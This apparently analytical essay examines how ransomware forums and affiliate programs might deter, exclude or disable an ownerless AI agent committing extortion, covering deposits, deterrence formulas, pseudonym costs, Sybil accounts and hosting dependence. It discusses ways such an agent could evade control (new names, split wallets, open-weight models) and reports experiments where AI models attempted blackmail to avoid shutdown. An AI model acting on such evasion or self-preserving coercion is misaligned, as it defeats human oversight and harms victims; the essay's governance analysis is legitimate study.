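A forum that holds a deposit can penalize an offender who never turns up. In *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026) studied 491 threads on the Exploit forum about crypters, tools that hide malicious software from antivirus programs. Moderators closed the threads of sellers who broke the rules or drew complaints, and demanded a deposit before reopening them. The study gives the amounts as $500 to $1,500 in one passage and $1,000 to $1,800 in another. One long-standing crypter service charged $3,000 a month, so a $1,500 deposit would equal about two weeks' income from a single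 customer. That is enough to refund a small sale but far too little to cover the damage from a crackdown.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar idea for lawful AI agents, which would lodge cryptocurrency as collateral for any damage they cause. It recommends making a human sponsor liable at first and moving gradually to insurance and collateral. Criminal forums already know how to hold collateral, but if the damage exceeds it, an ownerless agent has no sponsor to cover the rest.

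A forum used a fund of this kind after the Colonial Pipeline attack. DarkSide's operators shut down abruptly, and affiliates complained that they had not received their share of ransoms. Dark Reading's *The Dark Web Has Its Own People's Court* (2021) reports that administrators paid them from an escrow account set aside for such claims, even though DarkSide had gone. But the payments were for work the affiliates had done with DarkSide, and the article mentions no compensation for others who suffered from the crackdown.

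Most forums then stopped hearing ransomware disputes as part of their 2021 bans. The exclusion may have been partly for show. Vanian (2021), in *Online criminals have created their pseudo court system on the dark web*, reports that forums were telling the parties to avoid the word "ransomware", and that a researcher had noticed three to six ransomware-related cases a month on one forum. It isn't clear whether that count predates the ban. The three news reports all draw on research by the security firm Analyst1, so they don't independently confirm one another.

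Awards were modest, averaging less than $20,000 according to Vanian. Dark Reading describes a $2 million claim against two parties linked to Conti that failed after about six weeks. A community that wanted to punish an agent for a reckless ransomware attack would therefore have to rely mainly on the ransomware program, which may be able to withhold a payment much larger than any deposit.

### When a penalty is large enough

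An actor who cares only about profit will respect a red line if breaking it would cost more, on average, than it would bring in. For exclusion, the condition is

*q* × min(*V*, *c*) > *g*

where *q* is the chance that the community identifies and excludes the actor, *V* is the value of continued access, *c* is the cost of returning under a new name, and *g* is the gain from the forbidden attack. The formula takes the smaller of *V* and *c* because an excluded actor can choose between staying out, which costs *V*, and coming back, which costs *c*.

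Suppose access is worth $500,000 to an agent, and attacking a hospital carries a 30% chance of exclusion. If the agent can return for $5,000, the expected penalty is $1,500. If it can't return, the expected penalty is $150,000. An attack that earns the agent $100,000 makes sense only in the first case.

The next table varies the chance of exclusion and the cost of returning. The lowest chance of exclusion in it is the share of Darkode disputes that ended in a ban. That figure may be too low for an attack that has brought in the police, but it may also be too high, because many offences never lead to a complaint.

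| Chance of exclusion | Return costs $5,000 | Return costs $50,000 | Return is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $625 | $6,250 | $62,500 |
| 30% | $1,500 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| 100% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Better detection achieves little as long as the agent can return cheaply. Even if the community caught the agent every time, the penalty would be only $5,000 for an attack worth $100,000.

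Deposits and withheld ransom shares can make up some of the difference. If *D* is the deposit and *W* is the share that the program withholds, the condition becomes

*q* × [*D* + *W* + min(*V*, *c*)] > *g*

If the agent lost a $1,500 deposit and its whole $100,000 share, and could return for $5,000, getting caught would cost it $106,500. With a 30% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $31,950, which is over twenty times the penalty from exclusion alone but still less than the agent gains. The program would have to catch the agent about 94% of the time to make the attack unprofitable. To withhold the share, it would also have to receive the ransom before the agent did, which won't happen if the agent steals data and negotiates with the victim itself, as the Gentlemen affiliate Azazel apparently did.

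To be enough on its own, a deposit would have to exceed $333,000, more than 180 times the highest figure in the Exploit study. Few human affiliates could afford that, and those who could might not trust a forum with the money.

A human offender in the same position has more to lose. If members could find the real names of one in ten of the people they excluded, and the offender would pay $2 million to avoid exposure, the risk of exposure would add 0.3 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $60,000, to the expected penalty. That is forty times what exclusion contributes when returning costs $5,000. The figures are invented, but they show how a community with weak bans could still keep some order among people, whereas an ownerless agent would face only the ban.

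The value of access also depends on how long an actor expects to use it. North, on whom Lusthaus draws, added that cooperation is hard to sustain when the game is about to end. An agent that earns $20,000 a month and expects to continue for 25 months has $500,000 at stake, ignoring interest. If it expects to lose its servers within a month, it has only $20,000 at stake. With a 30% chance of a permanent ban, the expected penalty falls from $150,000 to $6,000. A community that drained an agent's funds but left it running could therefore make it more reckless.

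### Whether punishment needs someone who can suffer

All of this assumes that an agent would weigh a future loss against an immediate gain. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether punishing a machine makes sense, and only part of their disagreement is about that assumption.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the maker of a machine that learns may be unable to predict or control what it does, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought that a machine couldn't be responsible itself, because we can punish something only if we can imagine it suffering.

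Recent legal work raises more practical doubts about punishing AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) rejects holding agents responsible for their own crimes because it is unclear what punishing something without a body would mean. It adds that deterring many copies of an agent is difficult because each new copy starts from scratch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that penalties influence people through their bodies, assets and feelings, and that an agent has none of these "in the conventional sense". It concludes that punishing an agent afterwards has not been shown to affect what the agent does next.

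Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that the law can influence an agent whether or not it is conscious. They argue that an agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so if breaking a rule would lose it enough of these resources, doing so becomes a poor way to pursue the goal and a competent agent will refrain. In earlier work summarised in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Salib and Goldstein used game theory to argue that giving AI systems some private legal rights would help to deter them, because a system that can own property has property to lose.

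The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch took a position between the two in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They thought that a coherent case could be made for punishing AI and that punishment might have some deterrent effect. But they concluded that it would require changing the law too much, and that adjusting the laws that apply to people would be better.

A criminal forum can ignore most of the argument about blame, because its moderators need the agent to stop attacking hospitals, whether or not it deserves a ban or suffers from one. Angry members might still find it unsatisfying to punish something that feels nothing. For stopping the attacks, the doubts about memory and copies matter more than those about suffering.

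An agent that doesn't remember past penalties could still be deterred, because deterrence depends on what an actor expects. It could read the forum's rules or a thread about the last offender, and so could every new copy. The harder problem is that the copy that decides to attack may have nothing at stake afterwards. If it exists for a single job and has no interest in what happens to later copies, it loses nothing when the forum closes their account.

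Arbel and colleagues also accept that a penalty must fall on the right agent, which is difficult when agents can be copied. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans but run by AI systems, which would hold the money and use a digital certificate to prove which actions were its own. They expect the AI systems to guard the company's money and share control only with systems that have the same goals. A company that failed to do this would waste its money and eventually close.

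A criminal market has no register of such companies, but a shared wallet could serve a small part of the same purpose. If copies depend on one wallet, they all lose money when a program withholds a payment to it, so they have a reason to restrain each other. They could weaken that reason by dividing the money among separate wallets before an attack.

Penalties might also change which agents survive, even if no agent responded to threats. Agents that kept losing deposits and customers would run out of money sooner. The survivors would tend to be agents that avoided forbidden targets, but also those that were best at concealing their attacks.

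Threatening an agent could also backfire. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This is some evidence that models will act to prevent a future loss, which deterrence requires. But an agent that has done business with a program for a year may have a lot of information about the people who run it, and could threaten to send that information to the police. A human affiliate could make the same threat, but would usually risk arrest too.

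No published experiment seems to have put AI agents in a simulated criminal market and measured whether they attacked fewer forbidden targets as the expected penalty rose. Such a test could vary the chance of exclusion and the cost of returning separately. It would be better evidence about deterrence than any argument about whether a machine can suffer.

### Stopping an agent without changing its choices

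A community that can't deter an agent may still be able to disable it by taking away something it needs. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests ways to deal with agents that have no identifiable owner or guardian, including controlling their access to communication networks, making them pay for computing, and giving them bank accounts that stop working when the money runs out. An agent that foresaw these measures might change its behaviour to avoid them, but they would also hinder one that didn't.

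The same penalty can barely affect an agent or shut it down, depending on its finances. If the agent spends $10,000 a month on servers and processors, a lost $1,500 deposit would have covered about four and a half days of operation, and a withheld $100,000 ransom share would have covered ten months. With $20,000 in reserve and no other income, the agent would have to stop after two months without that share, even if it had not anticipated the loss.

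Disabling an agent has drawbacks too. The community must first find the agent and every copy that has its own money, whereas credible deterrence would also restrain agents that nobody had noticed yet. An affiliate program could get some of the benefits of both by paying every affiliate after a delay, so that it still held the money when news of a forbidden attack arrived. Human affiliates would dislike the delay and could leave for rivals that paid at once.

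A warning might be worth trying before either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that a range of mild and severe penalties, which helped the communities Ostrom studied, may work for AI agents too. An agent that attacked the food distributor may have lacked the information that hospitals depended on the company. The program could supply that information, list similar companies to avoid, and see whether the attacks stopped. A warning takes almost no effort, and the program could give one without deciding whether the affiliate was a machine.

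### Putting pressure on the people around it

The people who do business with an ownerless agent can still lose everything listed in the first table. A program's operators have incomes and reputations to protect and can go to prison. Other criminals could refuse to deal with them, a forum could close their recruitment thread, and a state that shelters them could threaten to stop. Nova's operators apparently gave in to this kind of pressure when they apologised for the attack in Uzbekistan and banned the affiliate.

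The deterrence condition suggests that pressure on a host could work where pressure on the agent fails. The agent might return under a new name for $5,000, but an established program would lose the brand that leads victims to pay and affiliates to join. Suppose access to the main forums is worth $10 million to the program, and rebuilding under another name would cost $4 million. If there is a 50% chance that the forums will exclude the program for keeping the agent, the expected penalty is $2 million, half the cost of rebuilding. That is twice the $1 million a year that the agent earned its host in the earlier example. The threat is much weaker against a new brand whose operators expect to rename it soon anyway, and someone still has to bear the cost of carrying it out.

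A front person is easier to frighten than a program but may not have much influence over the agent. Suppose the agent pays its front person $4,000 a month, and its attacks create a 5% chance each month that angry criminals will expose the front person. If the front person would pay $200,000 to avoid exposure, their expected loss is $10,000 a month, and they should resign unless the agent pays them more than that. The agent can raise their pay by about $6,000 a month, which is a small expense if it makes $100,000 from a single forbidden attack.

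The pressure would work better if nobody would take the job at any price, or if the front person could block the attacks. It might also work if the front person controlled some of the agent's money, because the community could then offer to leave them alone if they took it and walked away. None of this would work if the front person didn't know what the agent had been attacking, so the community would need to tell them first.

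Front people will try to limit what they can lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes the Roman *peculium*, a fund that owners gave to enslaved people to do business on the owner's behalf. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A front person who is liable for an agent only up to a $1,500 deposit has a similar arrangement. A forum that wants the front person to keep the agent under control has good reason to refuse this limit and hold them responsible for the whole loss.

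Lusthaus reports that a forum may expel members who vouched for an offender or make them compensate the victims. Such a rule would give a respected member a reason to watch an agent they had vouched for, though they might have no way to stop it. Severe penalties might also make members refuse to vouch for any stranger, human or not.

The community could also blame whoever created the agent. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses an "Orphan AI" that sets up its own company after its creator, "Parent", loses control of it. The law could still make Parent strictly liable, that is, liable without proof of fault, even if Parent could not have foreseen the loss of control. Criminals could apply the same rule to a creator they could find, if only to discourage others.

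*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* also points out that, under existing rules, an agent can't form a company without legal persons to oversee it. To own a company, an agent would therefore need people the community could pressure. It might not need such people if it kept its money in cryptocurrency and rented servers from criminals.

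## Cutting the agent off and keeping it out

Banning an account removes one nickname from one forum. To exclude an ownerless agent, criminals would also have to refuse to sell it the things it can't make for itself, whatever name it used. How much this hindered the agent would depend on how many other sellers there were and which of those things it could do without.

### What the agent would need from other criminals

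The table covers six things that an agent living off extortion might want. The last two columns are inferences.

| Need | Suppliers | Would one refusal matter? | What could replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Many at the cheap end, fewer at the expensive end | Only for the most valuable access | Breaking in without a broker |
| Extortion software | More than 100 programs | Hardly | Its own software, leaked tools, or theft without encryption |
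| A site for stolen data | Most programs run one | Hardly | A site of its own |
| Hosting | Unknown, but good criminal hosts seem scarce | Possibly | Ordinary hosting companies or hacked machines |
| Laundering | Unknown | Possibly | Spending cryptocurrency directly |
| A trusted name | A few leading programs | Yes | A new name that victims have less reason to believe |

Access brokers have become harder to count. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*, reports that ZeroFox found public listings fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 in early 2026, even though ransomware groups were claiming more victims. ZeroFox thinks many brokers moved to private channels, most often on the encrypted messenger Tox. Basic access cost an average of $1,427 in early 2023 and less than $500 by the third quarter of 2026. An administrator's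 login to a company's Windows network averaged about $8,000.

Cheap access is now a commodity, so an agent that one broker turned away could buy from another. Expensive access is sold through relationships, and a few sellers who know their customers could probably shut the agent out for longer. The market for cheap access may also have fewer sellers than it seems. VULONE's *Your Network Was Already On Sale*, which draws on the security company's own data, describes a public market controlled by a handful of sellers and mentions access to a hospital that sold for $240. If those sellers all refused the agent, it could still try to break in by itself, as the agents that Air and colleagues tested did against weak targets.

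If a ransomware program refused the agent, that would matter even less. Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge* (2026) shows that the number of active groups more than doubled between 2023 and June 2026. The average active group now lasts 4.9 months, down from over a year in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (2026). The agent might therefore outlast the program that banned it. Human affiliates already manage without a program. Europol found that experienced affiliates responded to police takedowns by starting their own operations with leaked ransomware builders, according to SC Media's *Ransomware crackdown increases cyber threat fragmentation*.

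The number of suppliers matters because the agent needs only one that is willing to sell to it. Suppose each of the 117 programs active in the third quarter of 2026 had a 95% chance of refusing the agent, and each decided independently. The chance that all of them refused would be 0.95^117, or about 0.25%. With only three programs, it would be about 86%. Real programs don't decide independently, and a warning that they all believed could lead most of them to refuse. But a new program that is short of affiliates has good reason to ignore the warning.

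An agent could also publish stolen data without a ransomware program's help, as the Gentlemen affiliate Azazel did on his own site. Help Net Security reports that a ransomware group called DeadLock keeps its leak site on smart contracts, which are code stored on a public blockchain. Other criminals would have no obvious way to stop an agent from using a blockchain.

Launderers are harder to assess because there seems to be no public count of them. The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy* describes criminals laundering ransoms through offshore exchanges and cryptocurrencies designed for privacy. A human offender eventually wants money to spend on a car or rent. An agent that rents servers with cryptocurrency might need a launderer much less, although some companies would refuse coins they could trace to a ransom.

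### Where exclusion would hurt most

Hosting is the one need an agent can't postpone, because it stops running if it loses every machine. A human affiliate who loses a server can take a month off. Some criminals rent from "bulletproof" hosts, which ignore complaints about their customers. Campobasso and colleagues note that these hosts may charge more than ordinary ones because competent providers are scarce. If the agent depended on them, a few refusals could seriously disrupt its operations.

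Two things weaken this threat. First, sellers of servers often leave orders to a bot, so they may never look at who is buying. *Where is Dmitry going?* (Allodi, Ricaldi and colleagues, 2024) examined 500 forum advertisements that linked to the messaging service Telegram and found that automated sales were most common for servers and internet traffic. Second, the agent could rent from ordinary hosting companies, which criminals don't control.

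Anyone can invent a new brand, but a reputation for returning files takes time to build. Small, short-lived groups have no incentive to keep their promises to victims, according to The Hacker News' *Ransomware's Fragmentation Reaches a Breaking Point While LockBit Returns* (2025).

Losing the trusted name of a ransomware program could cost the agent most of its income. Help Net Security cites figures from Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases, showing a median payment of $400,000 and payment in just under one in four incidents. Suppose the agent attacks ten companies a month, and each one that pays hands over $400,000. If a quarter of them pay under the trusted name and the program takes 20%, the agent earns $800,000 a month. If one in twenty pays under an unknown name, the agent earns $200,000, even though it keeps everything.

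Exclusion has cost the agent three-quarters of its income, but it still earns twenty times the $10,000 a month it spent on computing in an earlier example. If it also had to settle for small companies that pay $20,000 each, it would earn $10,000 and just cover its costs. Losing the trusted name would therefore be most dangerous to an agent that had also lost access to valuable victims.

The advantage of a famous name may be shrinking, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes a South African technology company, MIP Holdings, that paid The Gentlemen to delete its data. The group later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too. If leading programs behave like this, victims have less reason to prefer them to a stranger.

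### Where the business goes after a ban

XSS and Exploit banned ransomware advertising in May 2021, but recruiters soon had another forum. People connected with the Babuk ransomware group launched RAMP early that summer, according to LeMagIT's *Ransomware : les forces de l’ordre américaines mettent la main sur le trésor*. ZeroFox describes it as the only known dark web forum that explicitly allowed ransomware programs, and says that Qilin, LockBit and DragonForce all advertised there. Computer Weekly's *RAMP ransomware forum goes dark in probable FBI sting* reports that RAMP charged fees and restricted entry but still attracted several thousand members.

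RAMP may also have suited the Russian state. Computer Weekly quotes Yelisey Bohuslavskiy of the security company RedSense, who calls it an open secret that the forum had close ties to people around the Russian security services. He says ransomware had attracted so many new affiliates that the authorities were losing track of them, and RAMP encouraged them to make themselves visible. This is one analyst's claim, but if he is right, a state might prefer to let outcasts gather where it can watch them, which would give a banned agent somewhere to trade.

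After the FBI seized RAMP in January 2026, its users split up. Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026) describes two forums they moved to. T1erOne, which opened in early February, admits people who can show they have been active on other criminal forums or who pay $450. Rehub requires only a username, a password and the answer to a simple security question. DragonForce joined Rehub on the day RAMP went offline, and The Gentlemen and LockBit had been there since September 2025. An agent that T1erOne turned away could therefore have registered at Rehub and found The Gentlemen's recruitment advertisement.

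Relationships are still hard to rebuild after a move. Gibson (2026) reports in *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises* that Russian-speaking forums have struggled to replace the relationships that members built around XSS and RAMP. Bohuslavskiy expected RAMP's closure to hurt the least connected criminals most, because they relied on it for publicity and recruitment, and to have relatively little effect on established ones. A new agent would be among the least connected. After a year of good business, it might have enough private contacts to count as established, and a forum ban would then hurt it much less.

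Allodi and colleagues argue that offenders choose forums partly for their protections against being cheated, though with incomplete information. They found few such protections in about 1.1 million messages from 543 Telegram groups and channels, and concluded that Telegram by itself might support only low-value crime. But many of the forum advertisements they studied used Telegram for private conversations, so a seller could earn trust on a forum and do business elsewhere. An agent that lost its forum account might keep the customers it had already moved to Telegram, but it would struggle to find new ones there.

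Someone who leaves can even build a competitor. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the founder of The Gentlemen apparently took his pay dispute with Qilin to a forum and lost. By one count, his new program passed Qilin in the third quarter of 2026. Unlike a new agent, he had former colleagues to recruit, but his case shows that a forum's ruling can do little to remove a capable person from the trade.

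### The price of a cheap new name

An agent banned from a forum can also come back under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what a community loses when its members can change their names freely.

In their model, members meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Everyone can see the past behavior recorded under each name. When names are permanent, members can deter cheating by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. This fails if new names are free, because a member can cheat, earn 2, and return under a new name with no record.

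The community can prevent this by making newcomers pay dues. Established members sometimes cheat a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway to earn a good record. Changing names then becomes unattractive because it means paying the dues again. If a fraction *α* of members leaves in each round and newcomers replace them, the average member earns

1 − *α* / (2 − *α*)

per round, compared with 1 if names were permanent. With 10% turnover, dues cost the community about 5% of what it could have earned. With 20%, they cost about 11%.

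Friedman and Resnick considered gentler rules, such as trusting newcomers until somebody cheats. But in a large community somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round, so that rule leads to constant suspicion too. They proved that, under these conditions, no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting all newcomers.

Criminal forums already impose dues of this kind by charging fees or giving new sellers worse terms. They might need to charge far more to keep out an ownerless agent. Suppose 1,000 newcomers join a forum in a year and five of them are the same agent returning. If the forum charges everyone $20,000, the agent pays $100,000 and the other 995 newcomers pay $19.9 million. Most of those 995 would probably join a cheaper forum instead.

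Fees also burden poor members more than a rich agent. Friedman and Resnick show that when some members are much richer than others, a fee high enough to deter the rich can drive away the poor. T1erOne's $450 fee might matter to a teenager with a list of stolen passwords, but an agent that makes $100,000 from one ransom could pay it 222 times.

A forum could instead make newcomers wait or trade on poor terms for six months. This would delay the agent's return, which could be fatal if it was short of money. But waiting takes little of an agent's attention, and it might already have a second account that had completed the six months.

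### One agent with many accounts

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* examines networks of computers that store each other's files and check each other's work. A single hostile machine could defeat those checks by posing as several machines. The argument also applies to forums, because their members know each other mainly by username.

Without a trusted authority to certify identities, participants can ask a stranger to prove it is distinct from the others by completing a task that takes effort or resources. Douceur proved that an actor with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as at least ten participants. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the actor can pass as any number of participants, because it can reuse the same resources for each test. An agent that passed a forum's skill test on Monday could pass it again on Tuesday under another name.

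Vouching doesn't solve the problem. If a community accepts anyone whom two members vouch for, an actor that controls two accepted accounts can vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an actor with no accepted accounts can exploit members who check newcomers at different times. It could divide a community of 1,000 members into 500 pairs and show each pair a different name, giving it 500 names with two sponsors each. Real members would notice some of this, especially if they were penalized for bad recommendations.

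Deposits work better. Douceur notes that a tester can keep storage space occupied, unlike computing speed, so the same space can't be used to pass the next test. Similarly, money that backs one account can't back another at the same time. An agent with $20,000 could support only 13 accounts with deposits of $1,500 each. Deposits would still only limit the agent's accounts, not keep it out, and a rich agent could have more accounts than a poor human.

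A forum has a central authority, its administrator, which Douceur's networks lacked, but the administrator sees mostly nicknames too. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, and that in practice somebody has to do the checks by hand or in person. The certifier must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Friedman and Resnick proposed a certificate that would give each person one lasting pseudonym without revealing who they were. Criminals who used such certificates would face the difficulties with proof of personhood described earlier, and an agent could pay several people to obtain certificates for it.

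### When criminals attack each other

Some criminals go further than bans and break into each other's systems. The best-documented recent case is the attack on LockBit, though nobody knows whether a criminal was responsible. On May 7, 2025, visitors to LockBit's affiliate panels found a link to stolen data and a message, signed "xoxo from Prague", telling them not to commit crime. According to Cisco Talos' *xoxo to Prague* (2025), the data included nearly 60,000 Bitcoin addresses, login details with unencrypted passwords for 75 administrators and affiliates, and 4,423 messages from negotiations with 208 victims.

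*LockBit hacker group was hacked* dates the copy of the database to April 29, so the intruder may have had the data for about a week before anyone noticed. LockBit's operator confirmed the breach but denied losing any private keys, according to Paganini's *The LockBit ransomware site was breached, database dump was leaked online* (2025). The same message had appeared in April on the site of another ransomware group, Everest, according to Candid.Technology's *LockBit ransomware gangs website compromised* (2025). Nobody claimed either attack at the time. Digital Watch's *LockBit ransomware platform breached again* mentions suspicions of a rival or a vigilante, but the public evidence doesn't establish who was responsible.

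LockBit survived and released a new version of its ransomware that September, which had at least a dozen victims within a month. During 2026, however, it dropped out of the ten most active groups. Help Net Security reports that researchers' best explanation for the decline is the earlier police operation of 2024, after which affiliates found new partners and didn't come back.

Other cases are also hard to attribute. In September 2026 someone using the name of the ShinyHunters extortion group reportedly defaced the leak site of a rival, Cl0p, and demanded money and a public apology. Researchers questioned whether the intruder was ShinyHunters. A group called Ransom Busters claimed to have hacked several ransomware programs and offered victims decryption keys for $20,000 to $60,000. TechRadar's *Scammers pose as ransomware recovery agents* reports that researchers suspected the same affiliates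 who had attacked the victims of being behind it. So a claim that criminals have punished an agent would need checking, since the attacker could be a police force, a thief or the agent itself.

A leak would reveal an agent's servers and wallets, but it would also expose the messages of everyone who had done business with the agent, so those people would have good reason to oppose it. A break-in could do more damage if the intruder emptied the agent's wallet or deleted its files, though copies with their own money might carry on. An intruder might prefer to take control of the agent quietly and keep its earnings. The agent would then have an operator, whom the community could pressure if it found out.

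### Reporting the agent to police or a company

Criminals inform on each other, or at least expect others to. After the FBI seized RAMP, some members accused its administrator, known as Stallman, of cooperating with the authorities, though Rapid7 found no public evidence that the forum had been a police trap. Hoffmann (2026), writing for the security company VerXus, reports that the intelligence firm PRODAFT obtained RAMP's database and began recruiting informants among former members. A suspected member of ShinyHunters detained in Jordan was reportedly cooperating with American authorities.

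An arrested broker might be the most likely person to report an agent, because the information could help the broker get a shorter sentence. This doesn't require the community to agree on anything. Other criminals could complain anonymously to the company that hosts the agent or supplies its AI model, and a rival might do so just to remove a competitor.

There seems to be no public record of criminals reporting an agent in this way. They would have reason to hesitate, because other members who discovered the report might call the sender an informer, and the company's investigation might uncover the sender's own accounts. If the company tightened its checks on everyone, human criminals who used the same model would face them too. But one advantage of a complaint over a forum ban is that the company can check its own records and need not trust the person who complained.

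The company's options would depend on how the agent got access to its model. If the agent had its own account with an AI company, the company could close it. If the agent used stolen access keys, the company could cancel them, but the account would belong to another victim and the agent could buy more keys. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a seller who offered official access keys at 80% below the normal price and welcomed customers with "self-replicating AI agents". ReliaQuest couldn't fully verify the seller's claims, and the advertisement isn't evidence that such customers exist, but it does suggest that at least one supplier wouldn't refuse a buyer because it was an AI agent.

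Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the AI company cannot switch it off. Help Net Security reports that mentions of these models rose sharply on criminal forums during 2026. ReliaQuest also found forum members moving to them because they were more predictable, though less capable.

The hosting company can still turn off the server, so if an agent uses an open-weight model, complaining to an ordinary host would be more useful than complaining to the model's developer. Complaints would have to cover every machine running a copy, and a bulletproof host would ignore them. Criminals who wanted to remove an agent completely might need help from the police, who can go after many hosts at once but might also seize servers those criminals use.

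### Three ways it could end

A community that tried to keep an agent out might succeed fully, succeed only in the better forums and programs, or discover that the agent had never depended on the community. Investigators could look for different signs of each outcome.

| Outcome | Signs that would point to it | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Attacks with the agent's wallets or tools stop soon after a ban, and its attempts to buy elsewhere fail | Police or a host shut it down, it ran out of money, or it changed its tools |
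| Exclusion from elite circles | It leaves leading programs, appears on open forums or under new brands, buys cheap access and attacks smaller victims | It chose easier targets, or a human copied its methods |
| It never needed the community | It breaks in by itself, uses its own software and pays no known criminal supplier | Its purchases were private, or a human made them |

Full exclusion looks the least likely. It would need nearly every supplier to refuse the agent, including new programs short of affiliates and sellers who leave their sales to bots. It is more plausible for an agent that has little money and depends on one host or one launderer. Even then, the agent's disappearance would be weak evidence that the community had excluded it. Brands last 4.9 months on average, so if they are equally likely to close at any age, nearly one in five would disappear each month even without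 a ban.

The most plausible result for an agent that already does business with other criminals is exclusion from elite circles. Small groups whose members know each other, and private channels that sell expensive access, are the most able to keep it out and have the most to offer. Losing them could greatly reduce the agent's income but still leave it enough to keep running. It could easily afford access to a hospital for $240. The agent might also become more of a nuisance, since it would need more victims to earn the same amount.

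The JADEPUFFER attack is the nearest known example of an attacker that didn't need the community, though it had a human operator, who may have got the stolen administrator password from another criminal. According to ReliaQuest, members of one Russian-language forum argued that no one had built a capable "AI hacker" because models still made things up, couldn't keep track of enough of a task and would cost too much. The Hugging Face breach weakens the first two objections, since the agents there found unknown flaws and chose their own target. The objection about cost still stands, because those agents had a large company's computing power.

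Leaked databases could help investigators distinguish the second outcome from the third. If investigators have wallet addresses from an agent's attacks, they can search for those addresses in material like the LockBit leak or the records seized from RAMP. A match would show that the agent, or someone sharing its money, had dealt with the community. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, and it is becoming weaker as brokers move their sales into private channels.
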